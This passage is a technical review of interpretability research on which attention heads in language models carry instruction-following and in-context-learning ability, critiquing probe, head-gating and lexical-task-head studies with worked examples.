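A longer list helps only if different instructions rely on the same heads. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue that models follow instructions by coordinating many separate skills rather than by using a universal mechanism. They studied post-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks. Some tasks restrict form, such as the number of words or the use of the JSON data format, while others restrict content or style, such as topic, sentiment or formality.

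Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a response obeys its instruction. They trained nine specialist probes on one task each and a general probe on all nine tasks. If obeying an instruction produced the same activation pattern in every task, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists. Its mean accuracy was 68 per cent in Gemma, 72 in Llama and 63 in Qwen, compared with 75, 76 and 71 for the specialists.

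The description of the general probe as consistently worse overstates the result, because that probe beat the topic specialist in all three models. A specialist can also use cues that matter only for its own task, such as sentence length, so it could outperform the general probe even if a common signal existed.

Probes trained on one task transferred unevenly to others. In Llama, the topic probe reached 78 to 87 per cent on sentiment and on avoiding a given word, but other probes worked only on their own task. Rocchetti and Ferrara then removed from the activations every direction that a linear probe could use for one task, and tested the probe for another:

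normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent is a drop of 0.5, or half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Only a few pairs of tasks showed large drops, often in just one direction. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes.

This ablation measures damage to a probe, not to the model's answers, although Rocchetti and Ferrara call it causal. In Huang's ranking of causal claims, it supports decodability, the second of five levels. The models also processed existing responses during the test rather than following instructions themselves. The wrong responses were correct answers to a different version of the prompt, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words.

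In this design, the researchers supply the responses, so activations from before a response begins cannot reveal which one will follow. This undermines Rocchetti and Ferrara's interpretation of the probes' chance performance at that point as a sign that models do little planning. The result is therefore no objection to instruction function vectors, which researchers extract just before the answer.

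Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they intervened on the models. The division of labour between heads and neurons was similar in all six of their tasks, but the tasks shared few of their most important heads or neurons. Restoring the early neurons found for one task usually helped that task most, though it sometimes improved others too.

These tasks constrain free text, whereas naming a capital has one correct answer. The simpler instructions that Davidson and colleagues use may therefore share more heads. Even so, using a separate list of heads for each task could change how many heads demonstrations and instructions appear to share.

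## Learned gates that remove one ability and keep the other

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) puts an adjustable gate on every head in the model and fits all the gates together. A ranked list of heads, by contrast, depends on the researcher's choice of cutoff and on scores that treat each head separately. In the contrastive version of the method, the gates are fitted to preserve the model's answers after one kind of prompt while destroying them after the other.

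### How the gates work

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output, so a gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes its contribution. The gate acts before the layer mixes its heads' outputs, which avoids the coding error that Huang found in other ablation software. The gate also applies at every token, whereas the usual CIE measures a head's effect only at the last one. Gates can therefore detect heads that carry information from one demonstration to another.

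The model's weights stay fixed and only the gates change. With one number per head, fitting takes minutes even for a model with billions of parameters. The procedure minimizes

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ × Σ logit G(ℓ,j)

where x is a prompt, y is the correct continuation, and G(ℓ,j) is the gate on head j in layer ℓ. The first sum covers the dataset and the second covers all the heads. The logit of a gate is log[G / (1 − G)], which is strongly negative for a closed gate and strongly positive for an open one. Nam and colleagues clip it so that the second term cannot dominate the first.

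The first term falls when the model gives the correct text a higher probability, so minimizing it opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that do harm. It does not affect the gate of a head that makes no difference, which might end up open by accident. The second term is meant to identify such heads. A positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed, but too weakly to move the gate of a head that matters much.

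Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from that result, they fit them again with a positive λ to get G+ and with a negative λ to get G−. The two values for a head determine its class:

| Class of head | G+ | G− | Score | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 | G− | Performance falls |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 | 1 − G+ | Performance rises |
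| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 | G+ × (1 − G−) | No change |

### An example with two heads

Suppose heads A and B both pass on the information that the task is to name a capital, and either head alone is enough. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 if at least one head's gate is open and 0.1 if both are closed. The clipped logit is 4 for an open gate and −4 for a closed gate.

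| Open gates | Probability of the answer | First term of the loss | Loss with λ = 0.05 | Loss with λ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Only B | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 1.90 |

With the positive λ, the loss is lowest when both heads' gates are open, and with the negative λ, it is lowest when exactly one is open, so the model evidently needs one of the two heads. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would see no effect either time and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

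Whether the gate on head A or head B stays open is a matter of chance, because the two settings have the same loss. If A's gate stays open, the method classifies A as facilitating and B as irrelevant, but another run could do the reverse. A single fit therefore finds one set of heads that is enough for the task, and "irrelevant" means only that a head isn't needed in addition to that set.

Gates also detect two heads that work only as a pair, which CIE scores can miss. Closing either one raises the loss.

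### How stable the classes are

Nam and colleagues tested the classification on four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using datasets of mathematical, syntactic and common-sense problems. They fitted the gates from ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Removing heads in order of their facilitation scores lowered the probability of the correct text. Removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

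The classes of individual heads were much less stable. In the post-trained 3B model, only 0.7 per cent of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 for the syntax problems in all ten runs, but 72.8 per cent reached that score in at least one. For common-sense problems the figures were 3.0 and 68.2 per cent, and for mathematics 18.3 and 74.4 per cent. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The example with A and B shows how this could make the classes vary between runs, though noise in the fitting may also contribute.

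They also compared the gates to the causal scores that Todd and colleagues introduced. For six of Todd's tasks, including antonyms and capitals, they scored the heads with shuffled labels and picked out those more than three standard deviations above the mean. They then fitted ten sets of gates per task and took each head's highest facilitation score. The heads they had picked out had higher facilitation scores than the rest (p < 10⁻⁸). So the two methods agree fairly well about which heads can matter, though a single set of gates may miss some.

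### Keeping one kind of prompt and forgetting the other

Ordinary gates can't isolate the heads that identify a task. To produce antonyms from ten examples, the model has to work out that the examples show antonyms and also find the opposite of the new word. Closing the heads for either step ruins the answer. Nam and colleagues therefore compare two prompts for the same task, on the assumption that the steps for finding the opposite are common to both. Their contrastive loss is

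L(contrastive) = L(G; prompts to retain) − L(G; prompts to forget)

The loss used to train the gates is low when the model answers well after one kind of prompt and badly after the other. Training should therefore close the gates on heads that the model needs only for the prompts it is meant to forget, and leave open the gates on heads it needs for both kinds, because closing those would also damage the answers it is meant to keep.

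The demonstration prompts have ten word pairs and no description. The instruction prompts have a description, such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning", and one word pair. Comparing ten demonstrations with an instruction plus one demonstration is not quite the same as the contrast between demonstrations and instructions in Davidson and colleagues' work. Gates that destroy performance on the demonstration prompts may not remove every use of examples, because the instruction prompts, where performance is preserved, also contain one.

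Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth, holding out each task in turn. They ran these tests in both directions, forgetting demonstrations while retaining instructions and the reverse. All the tests used the post-trained 3B version of Llama 3.2.

The forgetting carried over to the new task almost completely. When the gates were there to suppress demonstrations, accuracy on the demonstration version of the held-out task dropped to zero. Gates fitted to suppress instructions had the same kind of effect on the instruction version. Retention was less reliable, as the results for turning singular nouns into plurals illustrate:

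| Gates | Accuracy with ten demonstrations | Accuracy with an instruction and one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to retain demonstrations and forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to retain instructions and forget demonstrations | 0% | 21% |

The fall from 98 to 21 per cent removes most of the ability the gates were supposed to preserve, though Nam and colleagues call it more modest than the fall to zero. By their count, instruction prompts still worked on three of the six held-out tasks (capitals, English to French, and present to past tense). Demonstration prompts still worked on four (capitalizing words, English to French, present to past tense, and plurals). Only translation and the past tense are on both lists, and antonyms are on neither.

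Even the plurals result is a double dissociation with crossing scores, so damage to one general resource cannot explain it. Accuracy starts at 98 per cent for both kinds of prompt, so neither had less room to fall. The tasks that determined the gates included no plurals, so the crossover avoids the circularity of Davidson and colleagues' table of causal effects.

### Separable abilities can still share most of their heads

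Suppose two abilities rely on the same nine heads and each also needs one head of its own. Closing the head that only one ability needs would destroy that ability and spare the other. Training the contrastive gates would lead to this solution and separate the two abilities perfectly, even though the abilities share 90 per cent of their heads.

The result is therefore compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding that, in this same model, the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt have seven in common. The gates can leave those shared heads open and close others. The separation does rule out the possibility that every head that matters for one kind of prompt matters just as much for the other.

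Nam and colleagues write in their abstract that instruction following and in-context learning rely on separable mechanisms. In their discussion of the results, they say only that the circuits may be separable at the level of heads and that this depends on the task. Where retention failed, they suspect that the heads that carry out the task overlap with those that identify it. The loss function is another possible explanation.

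### What the loss function encourages

Both halves of the contrastive loss contain the same penalty on the same gates, so the penalty cancels in the formula as printed. This leaves

Σ log P(correct answer, prompts to forget) − Σ log P(correct answer, prompts to retain)

If the fitting followed this formula exactly, it did not favor opening or closing the gates of unneeded heads, so the number of closed gates would be a poor measure of the circuit's size.

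A more serious problem is that the forgetting half of the loss has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a forgotten answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss by 4.6, even though the model already got that answer wrong almost every time. Reducing the probability of a retained answer from 0.9 to 0.09 raises the loss by only 2.3. Fitting can therefore lower the total loss by making a retained answer much less likely, as long as an already unlikely forgotten answer becomes even less likely. Some of the damage to retained prompts might come from this imbalance rather than from shared heads.

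The zeros also look too low for a model that has only lost the ability to infer a task from examples. Such a model should do about as well as it does after shuffled examples, and this one scored 19 per cent in that condition on Davidson and colleagues' wider set of tasks. A score of zero suggests that the gates steer the model away from the right answer. Researchers could check this by changing the loss so that it stops rewarding forgetting once the right answer is as improbable as it is after shuffled labels.

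Closing a gate can also disrupt later layers, as any zero ablation can. The retained prompts limit this damage because performance on them also depends on those layers, but on the forgotten prompts the damage is indistinguishable from a loss of task information.

### Whether fitting can manufacture a separation

Even if each gate could only be open or closed, the 3B model's 672 heads would allow 2⁶⁷² settings. Finding one setting that keeps the model's ability to follow instructions and removes its ability to use demonstrations proves that the network can be divided this way, but not that it handles the two kinds of prompt separately when all its heads are active.

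Research on masks, which are patterns of components to keep or switch off, gives some reason to think that selecting components can itself create an ability. In an extreme case, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a search through an image classifier whose weights were random and never trained. Keeping some weights and discarding others produced a subnetwork that matched a trained classifier, ResNet-34, on the ImageNet photographs, so the ability came from the selection alone. However, a mask over individual weights has far more possible settings than 672 gates, so this result mainly shows that the effect is possible in principle.

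*Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that masking selected attention heads can make language models perform particular tasks with no instruction in the prompt. *AHAMask* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the same with models that process audio, training one mask value per head. The masked models performed as well as models with written instructions, or better. A pattern of gates can therefore specify the task. If Nam and colleagues had tested their gates only on the tasks used for fitting, the gates might have supplied the task, and the model would not have needed to follow the instruction.

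Testing on held-out tasks largely addresses that objection. Gates fitted on the other five tasks cannot specify that the sixth is to name capitals, so a model that still names them must be getting the task from the prompt. This is the experiment's most valuable control, although all six tasks are short mappings from one word or name to another.

Held-out tasks do less to explain the forgetting. The sixth task uses the same two layouts as the other five, and these layouts differ in number of examples, prompt length and whether they include a descriptive sentence. Gates that disrupt the model whenever it reads ten question-and-answer pairs would suppress demonstrations of any task, including a new one. It would help to test the same gates on new layouts, for example prompts with three examples, examples joined by arrows, or an instruction without any example.

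### Controls that would test the separation

Fitting the contrastive gates with different random seeds would show whether the model has one natural division between the two abilities or many possible ones. If fits from ten seeds closed largely the same heads, that would suggest the division is real. Nam and colleagues fitted the ordinary gates with ten seeds and found that few heads kept the same class, so they recommend fitting more than once. They do not report a comparable check for the contrastive gates.

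They also don't report fitting gates to an arbitrary split, which would most directly test whether the method can separate almost anything. One could write the same demonstrations in two layouts, fit gates to retain one layout and forget the other, and test them on a held-out task. If this worked as well as separating demonstrations from instructions, the original result would be weak evidence about instructions in particular. Success would not be very surprising, because Opiełka and colleagues found nearly unrelated function vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A stricter check would be to divide the prompts into two random halves. The halves have no systematic difference, so gates that separate them should fail on new prompts.

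Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used such a control in an earlier paper, *Break It Down* (2023). They trained networks to spot the odd one out among four pictures or sentences by a rule with two parts. In one picture task, three of the images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. They then fitted a mask to find a subnetwork that could judge "inside" while ignoring "touching", and deleted that subnetwork to see whether the rest of the network could still judge "touching". The results mostly showed the expected separation. But when they repeated the procedure on randomly initialized networks, three of the patterns in their main results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. The control therefore strengthened most of the evidence, but those three patterns, which had looked convincing, no longer counted as support.

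An untrained language model would be a poor control for Nam and colleagues' experiment because it could not answer either kind of prompt. The arbitrary split would have to be used instead. Closing the same number of gates at random would be easier but less informative, since it would test whether random damage can separate the two abilities, whereas the concern is about damage optimized to separate them.

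Restricting the gates more tightly would also leave less room for an artificial solution. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) fits on-off gates to find the heads that make a model favour a statement from its prompt over the answer it would otherwise give. Its loss includes a term that rewards switching off fewer heads and another based on the model's predictions without the statement, before and after masking. Adding similar terms to the contrastive loss would favour small changes that preserve the model's other behaviour.

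The design of Lepori and colleagues also suggests a way to fit gates without rewarding damage. They searched for a subnetwork that could do one job, and separately tested the harm from deleting it. For prompts, a researcher would fit ordinary gates to demonstrations, remove the heads whose gates stay open, and then measure performance with instructions. Redundancy would make the result harder to interpret, because another set of heads might take over, as B does for A. The researcher would have to combine the heads from many fits before removing them, which could leave very little of the model, given how many heads are facilitating in at least one run.

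## Heads that represent the task alike under both kinds of prompt

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* offers the strongest evidence that demonstrations and instructions rely on common heads. Yang, Li and colleagues translate each head's output into words and select the heads whose words name the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On average, 73 per cent of these heads appear with both kinds of prompt.

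### Reading a head's output as words

At the end of the network, a language model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. The "logit lens" applies this comparison earlier, in this case to the output of a single head:

score(w) = u(w) · a(ℓ,j)

Here u(w) is the stored vector for token w, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the head would make most likely if its output went straight to the final step. Todd and colleagues decoded a whole function vector in the same way, and their capitals vector gave the names of cities.

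In the post-trained 8B Llama 3.1 model, head 25 in layer 16 writes "cities" and "towns" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list that pairs England with London and Korea with Seoul. After a prompt about which company makes the Mini E, a car, it writes "companies" and "firms". Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads. The words they write describe the task and do not give the answer, which for the first prompt would be "Tokyo".

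The output after demonstrations is more striking because the word "city" appears nowhere in that prompt, whereas after an instruction a head might simply copy it. Two heads seem to do something similar after "The antonym of push is", where they write "ant", the beginning of "antonym". Copying probably reduces the overlap, since it adds heads to the instruction list that have nothing to copy when the prompt contains only examples.

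### The rule for selecting heads

Yang and colleagues made a list of words for each of 17 tasks. The list for capitals includes "city", "capital" and their variants, and the list for antonyms includes "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse". A head counts as representing the task in a single prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on the task's list. It counts as representing the task under a kind of prompt if this happens in at least 10 per cent of prompts of that kind. The comparison includes only prompts that the model answers correctly.

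Random tokens would almost never satisfy this rule. The Llama 3.1 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so ten tokens drawn at random would include one from a list of 20 words about 0.16 per cent of the time.

The greater risk is that a head writes the right word without carrying any information about the task. A head that writes "cities" whenever a country's name appears would pass the test with both kinds of prompt, because every prompt in the capitals task contains a country. The rule has no uninformative baseline to exclude such a head. One could add a baseline by counting the heads that still write words from the capitals list when the prompt is just "Japan:" or asks about currencies.

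Yang and colleagues report that unrelated tasks often involve different lexical task heads, while similar tasks share many of them. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because each task has its own word list. A head that always wrote "cities" would count as a lexical task head for capitals but never for antonyms, so it would look specialized. The lists for naming a park's country and a landmark's country are nearly identical, so those two tasks would probably share many heads anyway. Head 25 in layer 16 is stronger evidence because the words it writes change with the task.

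The 10 per cent threshold is also low. A head that names the task in 90 per cent of instruction prompts and 10 per cent of demonstration prompts counts as common to both, but a head with 11 and 9 per cent does not. Yang and colleagues show how the number of heads varies with the threshold and the other settings. They also found similar heads when three other language models supplied the word lists. These checks concern the number and location of the heads, so they don't show how much the 73 per cent would change.

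### What the 73 per cent is a percentage of

Yang and colleagues describe the figure as the average share of a task's lexical task heads that both kinds of prompt have in common. They give no formula, and the choice matters if the two lists differ in length. Suppose the search finds 30 heads with demonstrations and 60 with instructions, and 22 heads are on both lists:

| Number of common heads divided by | Overlap |
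|---|---|
| Length of the shorter list (30) | 73% |
| Length of the longer list (60) | 37% |
| Average length of the lists (45) | 49% |
| Number of different heads on the two lists together (68) | 32% |

They also don't report the overlap expected by chance. If the other list had 60 heads, about 6 per cent of heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would be on it. The other list would need about 750 heads for chance alone to produce 73 per cent.

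Most of the published examples lie in layers 13 to 31, which contain 608 heads. Restricting the random draws to those layers raises the expected overlap to 10 per cent. A stricter comparison would include only heads that write recognizable words. If there were only 150 of these, two random lists of 60 would share 40 per cent of their heads on average. An overlap of 73 per cent would still be well above chance, but by a smaller margin than the first calculation suggests.

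### Moving the outputs between prompts

A head that names the task under both kinds of prompt might still have no effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a patching test. They took prompts that contain only the query, such as "Japan:", and that the model answers incorrectly. They then replaced the outputs of a task's lexical task heads with a multiple of those heads' average outputs from informative prompts:

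a(ℓ,j) := α × ā(ℓ,j; R)

Here R is the set of prompts that supplies the averages, and α is a scaling factor. The averages came from demonstrations, several wordings of the instruction, or prompts for a related task, such as naming a country's currency. Within each comparison, the heads and the receiving prompts stayed the same.

The averages from demonstrations and from instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from the related task, passed through the same heads, did not have the same effect. This control makes it unlikely that just any strong signal in these heads would produce the gain. It also addresses the problem that two tasks may use many of the same heads, because the result depends on what the heads output for the particular task.

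The result contrasts with Davidson and colleagues' incongruent vectors, which always did worse than the regular ones. Part of the contrast follows from how the heads were chosen. A lexical task head appears on both lists only if it writes words from the same word list after demonstrations and after instructions, which excludes heads that write something different in each case. But this rule doesn't guarantee that the outputs affect the answer, and it allows two separate sets of heads to write "opposite", one for each kind of prompt, so the overlap and the causal effect are real findings.

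The effect varied widely, from 10 to 90 per cent of task performance recovered. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism and matter more for some tasks than for others. On three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, strengthening the heads for both steps recovered 12 to 50 per cent.

These figures also depend on the scaling factor. In a programming example, the researchers strengthened heads that write "Python" while the model was completing a function in JavaScript. At a factor of 1, the model continued in JavaScript. At 6, it wrote Python code inside JavaScript comments, and at 10 it only repeated the word "Python". Across the coding problems, the model completed the code in Python 90 per cent of the time at a moderate factor. The heads' normal output was too weak to change the language in this example,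 so an amplified patch may overstate how much the heads contribute to an ordinary prompt.

### From naming the task to finding the answer

After the model has identified the task as naming a capital, it must still find "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues attribute this step to retrieval heads, which extract facts about the subject of the query. They identify these heads by the same rule as before, but with the correct answer in place of the word list. They report that these heads are also common to both kinds of prompt. This is less surprising than the result for lexical task heads, because the answer is the same after either prompt and some heads have to write it.

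When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads in prompts that had failed, more retrieval heads wrote the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. They suggest that the lexical task heads act as a filter. For example, Japan is associated with Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos, and the signal "city" would favour Tokyo.

The strength of this signal also helps explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that the model answers correctly activate more lexical task heads, and those heads produce larger outputs. As the researchers added examples, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs in 14 of the 17 tasks. Patching scaled averages from successful prompts into failed ones repaired some of the failures.

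A misleading example can strengthen the wrong task. In a list that pairs products with their makers, one example was "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where "North Korea" could be the missile's maker or its country. After a list with this pair, the model gave "America" for the Bluesmobile, a film car, instead of "Dodge". Such prompts tended to activate fewer of the heads that write words like "company" and to activate those for "country" more strongly. In another task, which was to pick the even number out of two, the model was right 94 per cent of the time after clear examples, but never when the examples also fitted the rule "pick the first number".

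The 73 per cent overlap was measured only on correctly answered prompts, where the signal was strong enough to produce the right answer, and the overlap might be lower on prompts the model got wrong. This restriction doesn't explain the disagreement with Davidson and colleagues, who also averaged the heads' outputs over correctly answered prompts.

The number task also shows the difficulty with word lists. The heads found for picking the even number write words such as "pair" and "two", which would fit any list of two numbers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are subjective and that their method may not extend to tasks without a short verbal description. The method can also miss heads that represent a task in a form the logit lens cannot translate into words.

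Some evidence suggests that representations that steer a model but cannot be read with the logit lens are common. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared how well function vectors steer a model with how well the logit lens works. Of 72 combinations of task and model, only three were readable but not steerable, and more were steerable but not readable. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, whereas the lens became informative only in layers 28 to 32. Nadaf computed function vectors as differences between averages, so the result does not apply directly to single heads, but it suggests that a search for readable words will miss some of what drives the model's behaviour.

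### Changing only the format of the demonstrations

Prompts with demonstrations and prompts with an instruction differ in layout as well as in the kind of information they give. Either could explain a difference between the heads that represent the task under each kind of prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues used demonstrations in every prompt format, yet changing the format altered both the selected heads and the function vectors. In the 70B Llama model, they ranked heads by causal effect separately for open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice examples. Only three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six of the top ten for multiple choice were in neither of the other lists.

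So 60 per cent of the multiple-choice list was specific to that format, even though no prompt gave an instruction instead of examples. When demonstrations are compared with instructions, the corresponding figures are 65 per cent in the 3B Llama model and 80 per cent in the 8B one. The comparison is rough because the models and list lengths differ, but changing the format can evidently replace most of the heads on a list of important ones.

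The three heads common to all formats produced outputs that grouped by concept within the multiple-choice prompts. But for the same concept, these outputs were nearly orthogonal between the multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, so the heads don't seem to carry a signal that is independent of format. The need to answer with a letter doesn't fully explain this, since the function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with the word itself. However, a multiple-choice question also requires the model to compare options, so changing the format changes part of the task.

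Patching between formats gave uneven results, too. Each row below shows the largest average effect of any head in the 70B model and how many of the five best heads match the usual top five:

| Averages from | Patched into | Largest effect | Matching heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 of 5 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 of 5 |
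| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 of 5 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 of 5 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 of 5 |

The method repeatedly finds the same heads, as Opiełka and colleagues emphasize, but mainly when the receiving prompt is open-ended. Patching from multiple-choice prompts into English open-ended prompts has more than ten times the effect of patching the other way. A strong asymmetry can therefore arise between two sets of demonstrations, which is a further reason for caution about the asymmetry that Davidson and colleagues report.

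Separating the effect of format from that of the kind of information requires at least two layouts for each kind of prompt. Suppose that two layouts of demonstrations shared 16 of their top 20 heads, while demonstrations and instructions shared seven. The kind of information would then seem to matter a great deal. If the two layouts shared only eight heads, most of the difference could be due to format. Davidson and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing short and long instructions, and their lists of heads changed little. However, a change in length is much milder than a change from open-ended to multiple-choice questions.

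### Selecting heads whose output stays similar

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way whatever the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity instead of the activations themselves. They wrote 50 prompts for each of seven concepts in three formats, 1,050 prompts in all. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. A second table contains a 1 for every pair that illustrates the same concept and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

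concept score(ℓ,j) = ρ(similarities of the head's outputs, same concept or not)

With 1,050 prompts there are 550,725 pairs, of which about 14 per cent illustrate the same concept. A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the score works:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms open-ended, antonyms multiple-choice | 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Plurals open-ended, plurals multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
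| Antonyms open-ended, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Antonyms multiple-choice, plurals multiple-choice | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Antonyms open-ended, plurals multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Antonyms multiple-choice, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Head A scores 0.83, the highest score possible here because the second column has only two values. Head B responds to format and scores −0.41. Neither score depends on the model's answer, so a head can score well without affecting behaviour.

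A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), built such vectors from the top three heads and reported that function vectors contain more than the relation between the words. It also found that more varied data in the causal search did not help locate heads for the underlying concept.

Concept vectors are more stable across formats than function vectors, but they still depend partly on format. In the 70B Llama model, the average cosine similarity between prompts with the same type of question was 0.55 for concept vectors and 0.90 for function vectors.

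### What the concept vectors can steer

Opiełka and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt has three examples of one concept, such as English antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then a query. Without intervention, the model tends to continue translating. The researchers added a multiple of a vector for the first concept and measured how much more probable the right English word became.

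For the query "salty", the 70B model initially gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent and the beginning of the French translation 49 per cent. The table shows which token gained most after the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
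| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector had the larger effect when the formats matched. When the formats differed, it introduced features of the prompts it came from, such as the French language or the bracket before a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector favoured the same English word each time. In another test, a concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so the output language seems to depend on the prompt rather than the vector.

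This example shows the method at its best. The researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the vector strength that maximized the average effect over all formats. In the 70B model, they used five heads and multiplied the vector by ten. Across the other concepts and models, concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but their effects varied less with the source format.

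Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors work well. Opiełka and colleagues infer that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that the prompt already suggests. To explain this difference, they suggest that concept heads might either detect the task and pass it to the heads that carry it out, or form a backup route that normally makes little difference.

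A later study suggests that concept heads do contribute to performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models abstract patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. They ranked the heads separately by concept score and by causal effect, then removed more and more of them from the top of each ranking. Removing concept heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For function vector heads, the difference was up to 42.6 points. Removing concept heads did more harm than random removal in all 17 models.

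When Pinier and colleagues removed heads in the order of the concept ranking, the excess damage didn't peak until they had removed 19.5 per cent of the heads, which would be about 1,000 in a 70B Llama model. Some of those heads may also have been function vector heads. Even the top-100 lists of concept and function vector heads that Opiełka and colleagues made for the 8B Llama model shared 28 heads. The damage therefore doesn't show how much concept heads contribute on their own.

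None of the formats in these experiments replaced the examples with an instruction. The experiments therefore did not test whether a head that represents "antonym" consistently across open-ended and multiple-choice examples represents it the same way after the instruction "Give the opposite of this word."

### How 73 per cent and four out of 20 can both be true

Yang and colleagues found their 73 per cent in the same post-trained 8B Llama model in which Davidson and colleagues found only four of 20 heads in common. The figures are compatible because they describe different heads. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the model's top 20 function vector heads and found little overlap.

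One model can easily contain both groups of heads. Two lists of 20 function vector heads with four in common contain 36 different heads. If each kind of prompt also had 60 lexical task heads for a given task, and 44 of them (73 per cent) were the same, those two lists would contain 76 different heads. Even if none of these were function vector heads, the total would be 112 of the model's 1,024 heads.

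The causal search may miss lexical task heads because shuffled labels still reveal the type of answer. A head that writes "cities" after correct examples will probably also write it after shuffled ones, so its CIE would be close to zero. This explanation works less well for antonyms, since shuffled pairs are usually no longer opposites. Decoding the same heads after shuffled examples would test the explanation.

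Another difference between the two searches is that Yang and colleagues list heads separately for each task, while Davidson and colleagues average each head's scores over 50 tasks. A head that raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.05 on one task and has no effect on the other 49 would have an average score of 0.001, far below the mean of 0.0067 for the top 20 instruction heads in this model. Such a head could still count towards the 73 per cent.

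Overlap percentages from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable either. Opiełka and colleagues compared concept heads with function vector heads in the base 8B model and found an overlap of 5 per cent for the top 20, 24 per cent for the top 50 and 28 per cent for the top 100. Random lists would overlap by about 2, 5 and 10 per cent. A list of 20 can thus make two groups look more separate than a longer list would.

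Different heads can also lead to a common signal elsewhere in the model. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied models that process both images and text. They report that examples and instructions, in either medium, lead to a common task vector, and that a vector from one medium can trigger the task in the other. This transfer shows that the vectors can have the same effect, though they might still be different vectors.

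Position in the prompt may also matter. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) distinguishes a representation of the task's identity, which is present fairly continuously through the prompt, from one that can transfer the task to a new prompt and appears only at certain tokens. The first kind doesn't change the model's answer, so it can't be the same as the signal in lexical task heads, which does. But here too, the information that identifies a task and the information that can start it are distributed differently within the same model.

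The simplest way to compare the two findings would be to run both searches on the same prompts, making a separate list of heads for each task and keeping all lists the same length. If lexical task heads still overlapped far more between the two kinds of prompt than function vector heads did, the difference would have to come from what the searches select for. If the gap narrowed, averaging over tasks and the 20-head cut-off would explain part of the apparent disagreement.

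## Removing one group of heads while sparing another

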